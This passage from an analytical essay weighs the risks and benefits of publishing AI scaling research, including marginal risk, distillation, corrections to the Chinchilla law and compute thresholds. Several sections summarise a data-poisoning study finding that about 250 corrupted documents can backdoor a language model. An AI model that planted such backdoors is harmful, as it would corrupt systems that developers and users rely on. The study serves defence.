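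Publication gave potential attackers a result that most of them could not have afforded to find themselves, even if it removed only a minor obstacle. By the 6ND formula, training the 72 models took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the rate Gadre and colleagues reported, that is roughly 930,000 A100 chip-hours, or $1.9 million at $2 per hour, compared with a few hundred dollars for refitting an ordinary loss law.

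### How these studies compare with a general scaling law

| | General language-model law | Protein or DNA law | Data-poisoning study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on natural sequences | Corrupted documents needed |
| Link to harm | Through general ability | Closer, but low loss does not make a working pathogen | Direct |
| What a misuser also needs | Chips, data and engineers | Chips, suitable data, a laboratory and trained staff | A way to get text into training data |
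| Who can respond | Nobody in particular | Data holders, model developers and DNA suppliers | Developers who train models |

More people could use the data-poisoning result than any of the others, because it requires no chips and no model. Defenders can also act on it most directly. A fairly small number of companies train the leading models, and each can check its data and test for backdoors without waiting for anyone else. Publication is easiest to justify when developers can respond this directly, provided that they do improve their defences.

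Far fewer people could use a biological scaling law to cause harm, but the worst outcome would be much more serious and the response is slower. Righetti and colleagues recommend that suppliers of made-to-order DNA screen their orders, which would stop some attempts regardless of which model produced the design. Screening depends on many companies and governments, and a scaling paper gives them little specific information to act on.

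Withholding part of a study protects against different things in poisoning and biology research. The main poisoning finding is a single number that anyone can read in the paper, so keeping the code private mostly stops people from repeating the experiment. In biology, the loss curve would help a misuser less than the weights, training code or rare data would, and researchers can publish the curve while keeping the others under graded access.

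## What an actor could obtain without the publication

A common defence of publishing scaling laws, that the knowledge would become available anyway, is much stronger for some actors than for others. Another group might find the same result, an employee might take it to a competitor, or a malicious actor might use an existing model. Even where the defence holds, the alternative may take months or years longer.

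### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this defence into a test of an open-weight model's marginal risk, with closed models and existing technology such as web search as the baseline. By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) could describe a "high-level consensus" that openness should be judged this way. The test has six steps:

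1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts make such images and few defences worked. The software result dates from early 2024, when open-weight models were far weaker at cyberattacks than they are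 now, so an assessor would have to repeat the analysis.

The same steps apply to a scaling law. Suppose a criminal group plans to spend $22,000 on training a model for fraud. Without a new paper, it can follow the Hoffmann law or download an open-weight model. If the new paper improves compute efficiency by a factor of 1.1, the group saves $2,000. Existing defences against fraud, such as spam filters and bank checks, work equally well however the group chose its model's size. The marginal risk is therefore small, unless the group's decision to go ahead depends on saving $2,000.

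Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not enough to decide on a release. It leaves out how the added risk compares with the benefits, what society loses if a developer withholds a model, and dangers nobody has thought of. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow, since users may later fine-tune the model or get around its safeguards. They recommend setting conditions that trigger a new evaluation. A scaling law can also become more useful after publication, for example when chips get cheaper and more people can afford to apply it.

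The test is also hard to carry out. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### How the example of GPT-3 spread

GPT-3 is the best-documented case of this kind of knowledge spreading. OpenAI published the model's design and training settings in May 2020, but not its weights or training code. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, traced how other developers caught up. Cottier also made the earlier estimates of what published hyperparameters and code save.

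Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concludes that they did not understand how useful it would be or how predictably performance would improve with scale. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up work on scaling at both companies by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

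The evidence for this is limited. A DeepMind researcher told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but DeepMind had already begun work on Gopher's predecessors. A former Google engineer thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise.

Other developers mainly lacked compute and, to a lesser extent, skilled staff. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but could not get enough chips. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B, two years after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on compute, including experiments, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. Newer chips explain part of the difference, and he also credits published research and open software with making the work easier.

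Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that a developer with a total compute budget of $2 million would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it could have paid for more mistakes and managed with about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. He was 85% confident that, in the first two years, every publicly known model of this kind came from a company with more than $10 million in capital or from a partnership with one. An individual or a typical criminal group could not have built one, no matter how much OpenAI had published.

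For Google and DeepMind, the exact constants in OpenAI's scaling law probably mattered less than the discovery that scaling worked so reliably. A company can reveal much of this to its rivals by selling access to a successful model, even if it keeps its methods secret. Public interest in GPT-3 stayed low for about six weeks after the paper appeared, then rose sharply in July 2020, when early users began posting examples of the model writing computer code.

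Every serious developer already knows that language models improve predictably with scale, so another paper that estimates the curve more precisely no longer changes anyone's basic strategy. The first scaling law for a new kind of model or training method could still change developers' strategies, as GPT-3 did.

### Independent discovery, imitation and hiring

Cottier estimates that, if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have discovered either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind them about six months later, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He based the estimate partly on trends in training compute before GPT-3, which suggested that the model arrived about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected.

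Rivals can move quickly once they know something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first did. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

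A developer who knows that a method works still has to run experiments. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model. Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for having a tenth of the compute of the leaders, who can also copy smaller companies' published work.

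Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI mentions researchers moving between OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, in both directions, but doesn't measure how much knowledge they took with them. Lower pay limits how many researchers move to some competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. A well-funded company or a state can gain knowledge by hiring, but a criminal group would struggle to recruit someone who has trained large models at a leading laboratory.

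### AI agents that discover scaling laws

AI agents may soon give less experienced developers another way to find a scaling law without relying on a published one. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent systems on 30 problems taken from public training records. For each problem, the agent had to find a formula that predicted the results of larger training runs that the agent could not see. The researchers chose problems on which a standard power law did poorly.

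They scored the formulas with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. When the agents received all the records of smaller runs at the start, their median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75. A standard law fitted to the same records scored 0.46.

In a harder version, the agents saw only a list of experiments and their costs, and had to choose which results to buy. Their median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The share of attempts that did no better than the average, or produced no score at all, rose from 11% to 32%. Agents that bought every result did about as well as before, so the main problem was their choice of experiments. They preferred cheap, small runs, but formulas that agree on small runs can give very different predictions for large ones.

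Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in the harder version, with a median of 0.57, while typically using only 4% of the budget needed to run all the experiments. The standard law scored lower even with every record. A developer with such an agent could therefore do without many published fits, though Meng and colleagues replayed finished experiments instead of having the agents train models.

These results suggest that training records help an unskilled developer more than the fitted formula does. Agents can already derive a formula from a good set of records, but they are much less reliable at deciding which experiments to run. Publishing the formula without the records therefore gives readers the part an agent could most easily produce.

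### Using a model that already exists

Someone who only wants to use a model doesn't need to train one, and most misusers don't need a research checkpoint because stronger models are already public. Running a model has long been far cheaper than building one. Cottier estimated in 2022 that a strong computer science graduate with a few months of preparation could use BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, to generate 150 million words in a day. The compute would have cost about $240.

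Someone who wants a model of their own can use distillation, which means sending questions to a stronger "teacher" model and training a smaller "student" model on its answers. This requires access to the teacher but no knowledge of how its makers trained it. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

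The gains can be large for narrow skills. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 3% of the problems in a school mathematics test after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions from leading commercial models. Before this training, the model scored below 1%, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the format. On a harder mathematics test, the worked solutions raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

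Broad ability is harder to transfer. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

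The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score in mathematics but less than half of it in science. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, and by more for someone who cares about only one skill.

That exception matters for misuse, since a malicious actor may need only one skill. But a closed teacher may refuse dangerous questions, and its provider can ban the actor's account. An open-weight teacher avoids both problems, though anyone able to run it could often use it directly instead of training a student. Distillation is therefore mainly an alternative for companies that want to build competitive models cheaply.

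### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, describes distillation as "the core" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies say the companies used intermediaries to hide where requests came from, and that distillation saved them much time and money.

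The advisory lists which models each company used but is less convincing about how much using them helped. It also includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although the original versions of both came out by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the US think tank SCSP, compiles Anthropic's published figures on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified these counts. It acknowledges that benchmark scores can't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation and how much from their own engineering.

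The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated how much these exchanges could help in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written before the figure for Alibaba was public. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. The exchanges of MiniMax and Moonshot might contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could noticeably improve the later stages of training. For comparison, one of the datasets used at that stage for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens.

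Lambert still doubts that distillation is crucial. Training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a student model worse, and the best models now also need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts, for which developers must supply their own compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls distillation helpful but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

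A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and described distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Public evidence supports the claim that distillation happened on a large scale, but not the claim that it explains most of the progress.

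The dispute has limited bearing on publication decisions, because these companies would lose little if a single paper stayed unpublished, whichever side is right. If Washington is right, they have a shortcut that would still work if scaling papers were withheld, and if its critics are right, they have strong research teams that could refit a scaling law without help.

### The value of delay

Even if someone else is certain to find a result, withholding it can postpone the harm. If people who use a method cause an expected harm of h per month, and withholding the method delays its use by d months, the delay prevents harm of about h × d. Cottier's interval for GPT-3 is 1 to 18 months, so the benefit could vary 18-fold.

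The delay depends on how many others are looking for the result. Suppose each of three groups would need 18 months on average to find it alone, with the same chance of success every month. If they work independently, the first discovery comes after an average of 18/3 = 6 months. With nine groups, the average is two months. Secrecy therefore delays discovery less in a popular field, such as scaling laws for language models, than in a specialised one.

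OpenAI and DeepMind have both delayed publishing papers, apparently in part to limit access to powerful models. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. He thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, though he didn't estimate by how much. An OpenAI employee saw less value in delay, telling the researcher Toby Shevlane that "it's months, it doesn't really count".

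Delaying publication is most useful when someone uses the time to prepare. A private warning before publication that 250 documents could corrupt a model could have given each developer time to check its data. A general scaling law reveals no particular weakness to fix, so a delay mostly postpones harm without making it less likely later, and it also makes honest researchers wait.

### How small contributions add up

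Papers with small effects can add up to a large change, just as a series of slightly better open-weight models can. Suppose 21 successive papers each improve compute efficiency by a factor of 1.1. An assessor could reasonably approve every one, since each saves only about 9% of the compute. Together they reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1^21 ≈ 7.4, about as much as the 7.5-fold shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured across the field. Published papers account for only part of that shared progress.

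If two groups publish the same scaling law in the same month, withholding only one of the papers would change nothing, because readers would still have the other. Each paper therefore has no marginal risk, even though readers would not have the law if both groups had withheld it.

Papers and tools can also be more useful together than separately. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each published piece makes the next step easier for people trying to copy a closed model. Nvidia released Megatron-LM, a program for training large language models, in 2019. Developers later used its code to build OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and Jurassic-1-Jumbo. Someone assessing Megatron-LM in 2019 could not have accounted for the later papers and datasets that made it so useful.

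No single group controls the literature, and an author who withholds one of 21 papers still leaves readers with the other 20. The accumulation argument therefore supports agreements between many researchers better than it supports one researcher withholding work alone. Such agreements are hard to reach. Cottier guessed that, each year, private talks between leading developers had a 20% chance of keeping at least one insight as important as the Hoffmann law unpublished, with an interval of 1% to 50%. The benefits of open research also accumulate, and a fair assessment of the whole literature would have to include them.

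### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Developers' internal records would show how often they discover results independently. An outside researcher could ask several leading companies, in confidence, when they first obtained results that others later published. If most had the results before publication, then publication gave these companies little. The answers would not cover smaller developers, who might never have found the results alone.

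It would also help to compare methods that developers published in full with equally important ones they kept secret. If rivals adopted both at about the same speed, knowing that a method works would matter more than having the instructions. Rivals imitated o1 quickly, which suggests this is true, but nobody knows how much faster they would have done it with published instructions.

Researchers could test the accumulation argument directly by giving three similar teams the same compute and asking each to train the best model it can. One team would have the whole literature, another everything except one paper, and the third everything except work published in the past three years. If removing one paper made no difference but removing three years of work made a large difference, tests of single papers would miss most of the effect. AI agents could replace the human teams at lower cost, but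 only if their training data did not include the withheld papers.

For distillation, developers could instead train the same base model with and without a stronger model's outputs, using equal compute, and measure the difference across many skills. A real interruption would be even more informative. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) focuses on how large the gap between US and Chinese models would be if US companies slowed down. Companies that depend heavily on American models would slow down too, while companies with strong research of their own would keep catching up.

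## What open scaling research gives to safety, science and oversight

A scaling study that adds a small risk may still be worth publishing if its benefits are large enough. Open scaling research has let outsiders correct influential mistakes and study models they could not afford to train. Its supporters also believe it helps governments regulate AI and defenders prepare for misuse, but the evidence for those benefits is weaker.

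### Correcting published laws

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best split between model size and data. Two of them gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The third, which other researchers have reused most, was the formula with the constants E, A, B, α and β. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the formula's published constants were wrong.

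They did not have the results of DeepMind's individual training runs, so they recovered them from a chart in the paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. This produced 240 usable data points out of more than 400, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They also found more precise values for the paper's constants in comments that DeepMind's researchers had left in its source file.

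The published formula fitted these points badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had also given an implausibly narrow interval for the exponent for the best model size, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

There were two causes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by a factor of (10^11)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13 for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The program that fitted the curve had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this second cause after the first version of the critique appeared. The corrected law is:

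L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At Chinchilla's training compute, the rounded constants put the optimum at about 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens. The corrected constants put it at about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly the model DeepMind built. If the corrected law is right, a developer who followed the rounded constants would use about a quarter more compute than necessary.

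The correction also changes the estimate of what the Hoffmann rule was worth to DeepMind. The original constants suggest that Gopher used 3.9 times as much compute as it needed to. With the corrected constants, its reducible loss is:

482.01/(2.8 × 10^11)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(3 × 10^11)^0.3658 = 0.050 + 0.132 = 0.182

A model with 45.7 billion parameters trained on 914 billion tokens reaches the same 0.182 with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what Gopher used. The gain therefore falls from 3.9 to 2.0. The corrected constants are also uncertain, since B is estimated at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. But a mistake in one published formula can double an estimate of how much compute a publication saves.

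### Why two famous laws disagreed

OpenAI's 2020 study recommended much faster growth in model size than DeepMind did, and DeepMind's researchers suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the difference. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using more than 900 training runs on models of up to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced OpenAI's result and then changed the setup step by step. The table shows their results on the RefinedWeb text collection.

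| Setup | Exponent for best model size | Growth in model size for ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of OpenAI's setup | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Also count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

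DeepMind's exponent of about 0.5 corresponds to growth of 3.2 times. OpenAI's published figure of 5.5 times included an adjustment for batch size. Without that adjustment, it would have been about 7.6 times.

The largest change came from counting the compute of the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction. OpenAI had left it out, understating the total by roughly 10% for large models and 90% for the smallest. The second problem was the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. OpenAI had made it 1.57 billion tokens long for every model, so the small ones reached their best stopping point before it ended or soon after.

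Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered the loss but hardly changed the best split of compute between model size and training data, so DeepMind's explanation was mostly wrong. This may help explain why Choshen and colleagues could fit accurate laws to losses from the middle of unfinished runs, even though they could not justify this in theory.

### How much openness the corrections needed

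Porian and colleagues took most of their starting settings from the search by Gadre and colleagues. They used public text and an open training program, and released their own code, data and checkpoints. Besiroglu and colleagues had only a chart and a source file, which were enough to show that the fit was wrong. But the original researchers had to explain why, and the correction came two years after the paper.

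Many scaling papers leave out information that critics need to check their results. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found a numerical law in 45, but only 28 described their curve-fitting method, 19 provided analysis code and 17 provided scores or checkpoints.

Kricheli and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they tested whether published studies had varied the ratio of tokens to parameters enough. They could test only 24 of 206 candidates, because the rest either did not fit a law in both model size and data or did not report which models the researchers had trained. Thirteen of the 24 failed, most by a modest margin, and Kricheli and colleagues don't regard such fits as useless.

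Their own experiments show how much the choice of runs can matter. On Wikipedia text, one set of runs implied that the model should be 2.3 times larger when compute increases tenfold. A second set, trained the same way but with a wider spread of ratios, implied 4.8 times. The second fit has its own problems, since it puts the irreducible loss at zero. A reader who saw only one of these recommendations, without the individual results, could not tell how fragile it was.

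If scaling research were restricted, laboratories could still share their records with a few experts on request. That would be enough for many checks, but each laboratory would decide who may look for mistakes in its own work, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues needed nobody's permission. A corrected law also helps malicious developers as much as honest ones, although a criminal group would rarely go ahead only because it could save a fifth of the compute.

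### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Compute is convenient because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model for dangerous abilities. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens will need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. But a compute threshold only makes sense as a safety rule if more compute reliably produces more capable models, and scaling laws are a large part of the public evidence that it does.

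Public research also shows flaws in such thresholds. Under the corrected Hoffmann law, Gopher and a model trained with half as much compute have the same loss, so a threshold set between them would cover only one. Thresholds also become less reliable as training methods improve. Mertens and colleagues estimated that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given test score 7.5-fold between 2023 and early 2025. At that rate, a developer in early 2025 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP with about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold.

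The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold as algorithms improve, but to do this well it needs measurements of the improvement. If only the leading developers had these measurements, the Commission would depend on figures from the companies it regulates. The 7.5-fold estimate comes from a test of academic knowledge, so it is at best a rough guide to how fast dangerous abilities are becoming cheaper.

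Governments could also require developers to report their scaling results confidentially. This would give regulators better data than any university can produce, without giving misusers access to it. It is a serious alternative to publication for the largest models, but outside researchers could not check the regulator's reasoning, and small countries without such reporting rules would have no data of their own.

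### Warning of new abilities

If the public could predict dangerous abilities before they appeared, governments and companies would have time to prepare. Scaling laws predict loss accurately, but they are less helpful for predicting these abilities.

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extended before it becomes inaccurate. Only 13 of the papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/20,000 of the European threshold. Researchers also disagree about whether large models gain new abilities suddenly or only appear to because of how people measure those abilities.

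Gadre and colleagues' forecasts for individual tests were poor even over a much shorter extrapolation. A government could use their scaling law to predict that larger training runs would produce better models, but not to predict when a model would be able to write working malware.

Studies of a single danger have given better warnings. Souly and colleagues measured the effects of data poisoning directly instead of inferring the danger from loss on ordinary text, so their results gave developers reason to doubt that training on more data will protect larger models from poisoning.

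### Research outside the large companies

Researchers at universities and non-profits can rarely afford to train a series of large models. Repeating just the six largest test runs by Gadre and colleagues would cost about $174,000. Outsiders can query a company's finished models instead, but Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that this supports only some kinds of research.

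| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some model can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Measure one model or compare several | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain how a model works internally | No | Sometimes, but the work may also need training data or code |

Closed models cause problems for research because companies sometimes change them without announcing it. In 2023, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released three months apart differed by as much as 60% on a test of recognising prime numbers. Companies also withdraw old models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them.

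The second problem is that a commercial chatbot contains more than a language model. It may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools, so a researcher can't tell which part caused a result. A closed system may also return only text, without the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. Many methods for estimating a model's confidence, including some used in research on medical diagnosis, need those probabilities.

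Open scaling suites can give researchers more than ordinary open weights because they often include the training data, the code and checkpoints from different points in training. Souly and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints to plant a backdoor partway through training and watch it weaken. Meng and colleagues used public training records to test how well AI agents discover scaling laws.

Open releases also helped Kricheli and colleagues find the limits of their result. The advantage of varied token ratios disappeared when they examined larger models that other groups had trained. They could not have trained those models with the resources they used for their main experiments, so without the releases they would probably have overstated how widely their finding applies.

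The main weakness of this research is that the open models are often much smaller and older than the ones people worry about. A backdoor that fades in Pythia may not fade in a leading commercial model. Companies could address this by giving selected researchers deeper access to fixed versions of closed models and keeping those versions available. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that offers this with reliable guarantees.

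### How little AI companies publish

John Ioannidis, a metascientist at Stanford University, examined how much young AI companies contribute to the scientific literature. 许 (2026) describes the results in a Chinese news report, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper").

Ioannidis and colleagues studied all 317 private AI companies that were worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted papers and preprints on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author, which suggests the company led the work. More than half of the companies had none. The others produced 2,077, and the top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations. OpenAI alone received nearly 40%, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

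The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which AI companies often use to announce models and release code, so it doesn't show that these companies publish nothing useful. It also covers only privately held companies, so it excludes research by Google and Meta. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that the format matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results.

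Companies also have good commercial reasons not to publish. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, points out that patents protect published discoveries in the drug industry, while AI companies gain little from disclosure. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and competitors built products on it without paying. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that AI companies are withholding key information.

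If companies publish less, universities and non-profits will supply a larger share of public knowledge about scaling. Restrictions on their work would then harm outsiders more than they would have in 2020, when OpenAI published its own scaling laws. They would harm the leading companies much less, since those companies can run their own studies. But Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that both published and secret research may speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

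### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe developed a way to compare these effects in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. For attackers, they ask two main questions: could the attackers get the knowledge without the publication, and are they able to use it? They ask the same about defenders, and add three more:

- How many people will work on a solution because of the publication?
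- Does an effective solution exist?
- How hard is it to put that solution into use everywhere?

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers ignore the argument that another group will soon publish the same result, and instead ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. This conflicts with the usual test of marginal risk. It accounts for how small contributions add up, but it can also lead a researcher to withhold a result that readers will get anyway.

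Many arguments for openness in AI come from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is a poor model for AI research. In software, a programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the same flaw without help.

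Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and its lock system. Publication gave burglars a method that building owners could fully block only by replacing their locks, which was expensive. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect people from a nuclear explosion.

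AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that. Automatic detection helps only partly. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles, and in its developers' tests, the articles left after a detector had filtered its output were harder to detect. Screening phone calls for artificial voices could require constant surveillance and would flag some innocent callers.

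Under this framework, a general scaling law does little for states and large companies, which can fit their own, or for most individuals, who can't afford to use one. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the people between these extremes to benefit most, since they can apply a result but could not have found it. For a scaling law, this probably means a small company or a well-funded criminal group that can train models but has no research team.

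Different parts of a publication can help different people. A new insight is most useful to skilled researchers who had nearly found it themselves. Code helps those with less skill, and trained weights help those who can't pay for training. Withholding the weights would therefore not hinder a company that needed only the scaling law.

Defenders gain little direct protection from a scaling law. A bank can't improve its fraud filter by learning the best number of tokens per parameter. Governments can oversee the small number of developers that carry out large training runs, which is the nearest thing to a countermeasure, but this would not stop a criminal group that trains a much smaller model. Publishing the data-poisoning study is more like disclosing a software flaw, because it identifies a specific weakness that a few developers can act on.

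On security alone, a general scaling law probably helps attackers slightly more than defenders, although both effects are small. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave other benefits out of their framework, including scientific progress, economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories. The case for publishing a general scaling law therefore rests mainly on those benefits.

### Christiano's case for sharing information about capabilities

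Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then led the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 that people should share more about what existing AI systems can and can't do. He was writing about language-model agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. The centre's evaluation team, which later became METR, was deciding how much of its work to publish.

Christiano accepted that this information could speed up AI development by attracting investment and showing developers what to improve. But he thought the greatest danger over the next few years was that powerful AI would take society by surprise. In his view, realistic improvements in public understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress.

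Christiano also argued that faster progress on agents would take away less time than it seems. If companies neglect agents while language models improve, a small later investment could produce a sudden jump in ability. Early work uses up some of the easy improvements, which slows later progress. He guessed that speeding up agents by one day now would delay later progress by about half a day, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He valued the later time more because people would know more about the systems they faced.

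His last argument was that agents are relatively safe because they work through steps that people can read. At a given level of ability, he therefore preferred a smaller model with more visible steps to a larger one that does more of its reasoning internally.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an organisation that supports AI safety research, rejected this last argument. He expected developers to get better agents by training them directly on complicated tasks, which would make the agents' reasoning harder to inspect. Developers have since come to rely heavily on this kind of training, so his forecast was at least partly right. He still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, because he didn't think its benefits depended on agents being safe.

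Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, saw no workable plan for what people would do once they learned that dangerous abilities had arrived. He thought evaluations might miss the real problems and make everyone feel safer than they were. Some knowledge of capabilities was probably necessary, he thought, but he would have preferred more effort on strict limits to how capable AI systems may become. Neither published evidence nor compute thresholds offer much protection if nobody acts on them.

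### A survey of AI safety specialists

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at the US funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do, but expected the work to bring powerful AI somewhat closer. She worried about the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could each take a risky step and the most optimistic one does, even though most of the others would object.

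Cotra therefore asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI whether the funding would do more good than harm, and 30 replied.

| Overall view | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, a majority of those asked, 25 of 47, would still have been in favour. The respondents were less certain than the totals suggest, since 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn or find the question complicated. Soares answered that he had no idea, and Habryka leaned positive.

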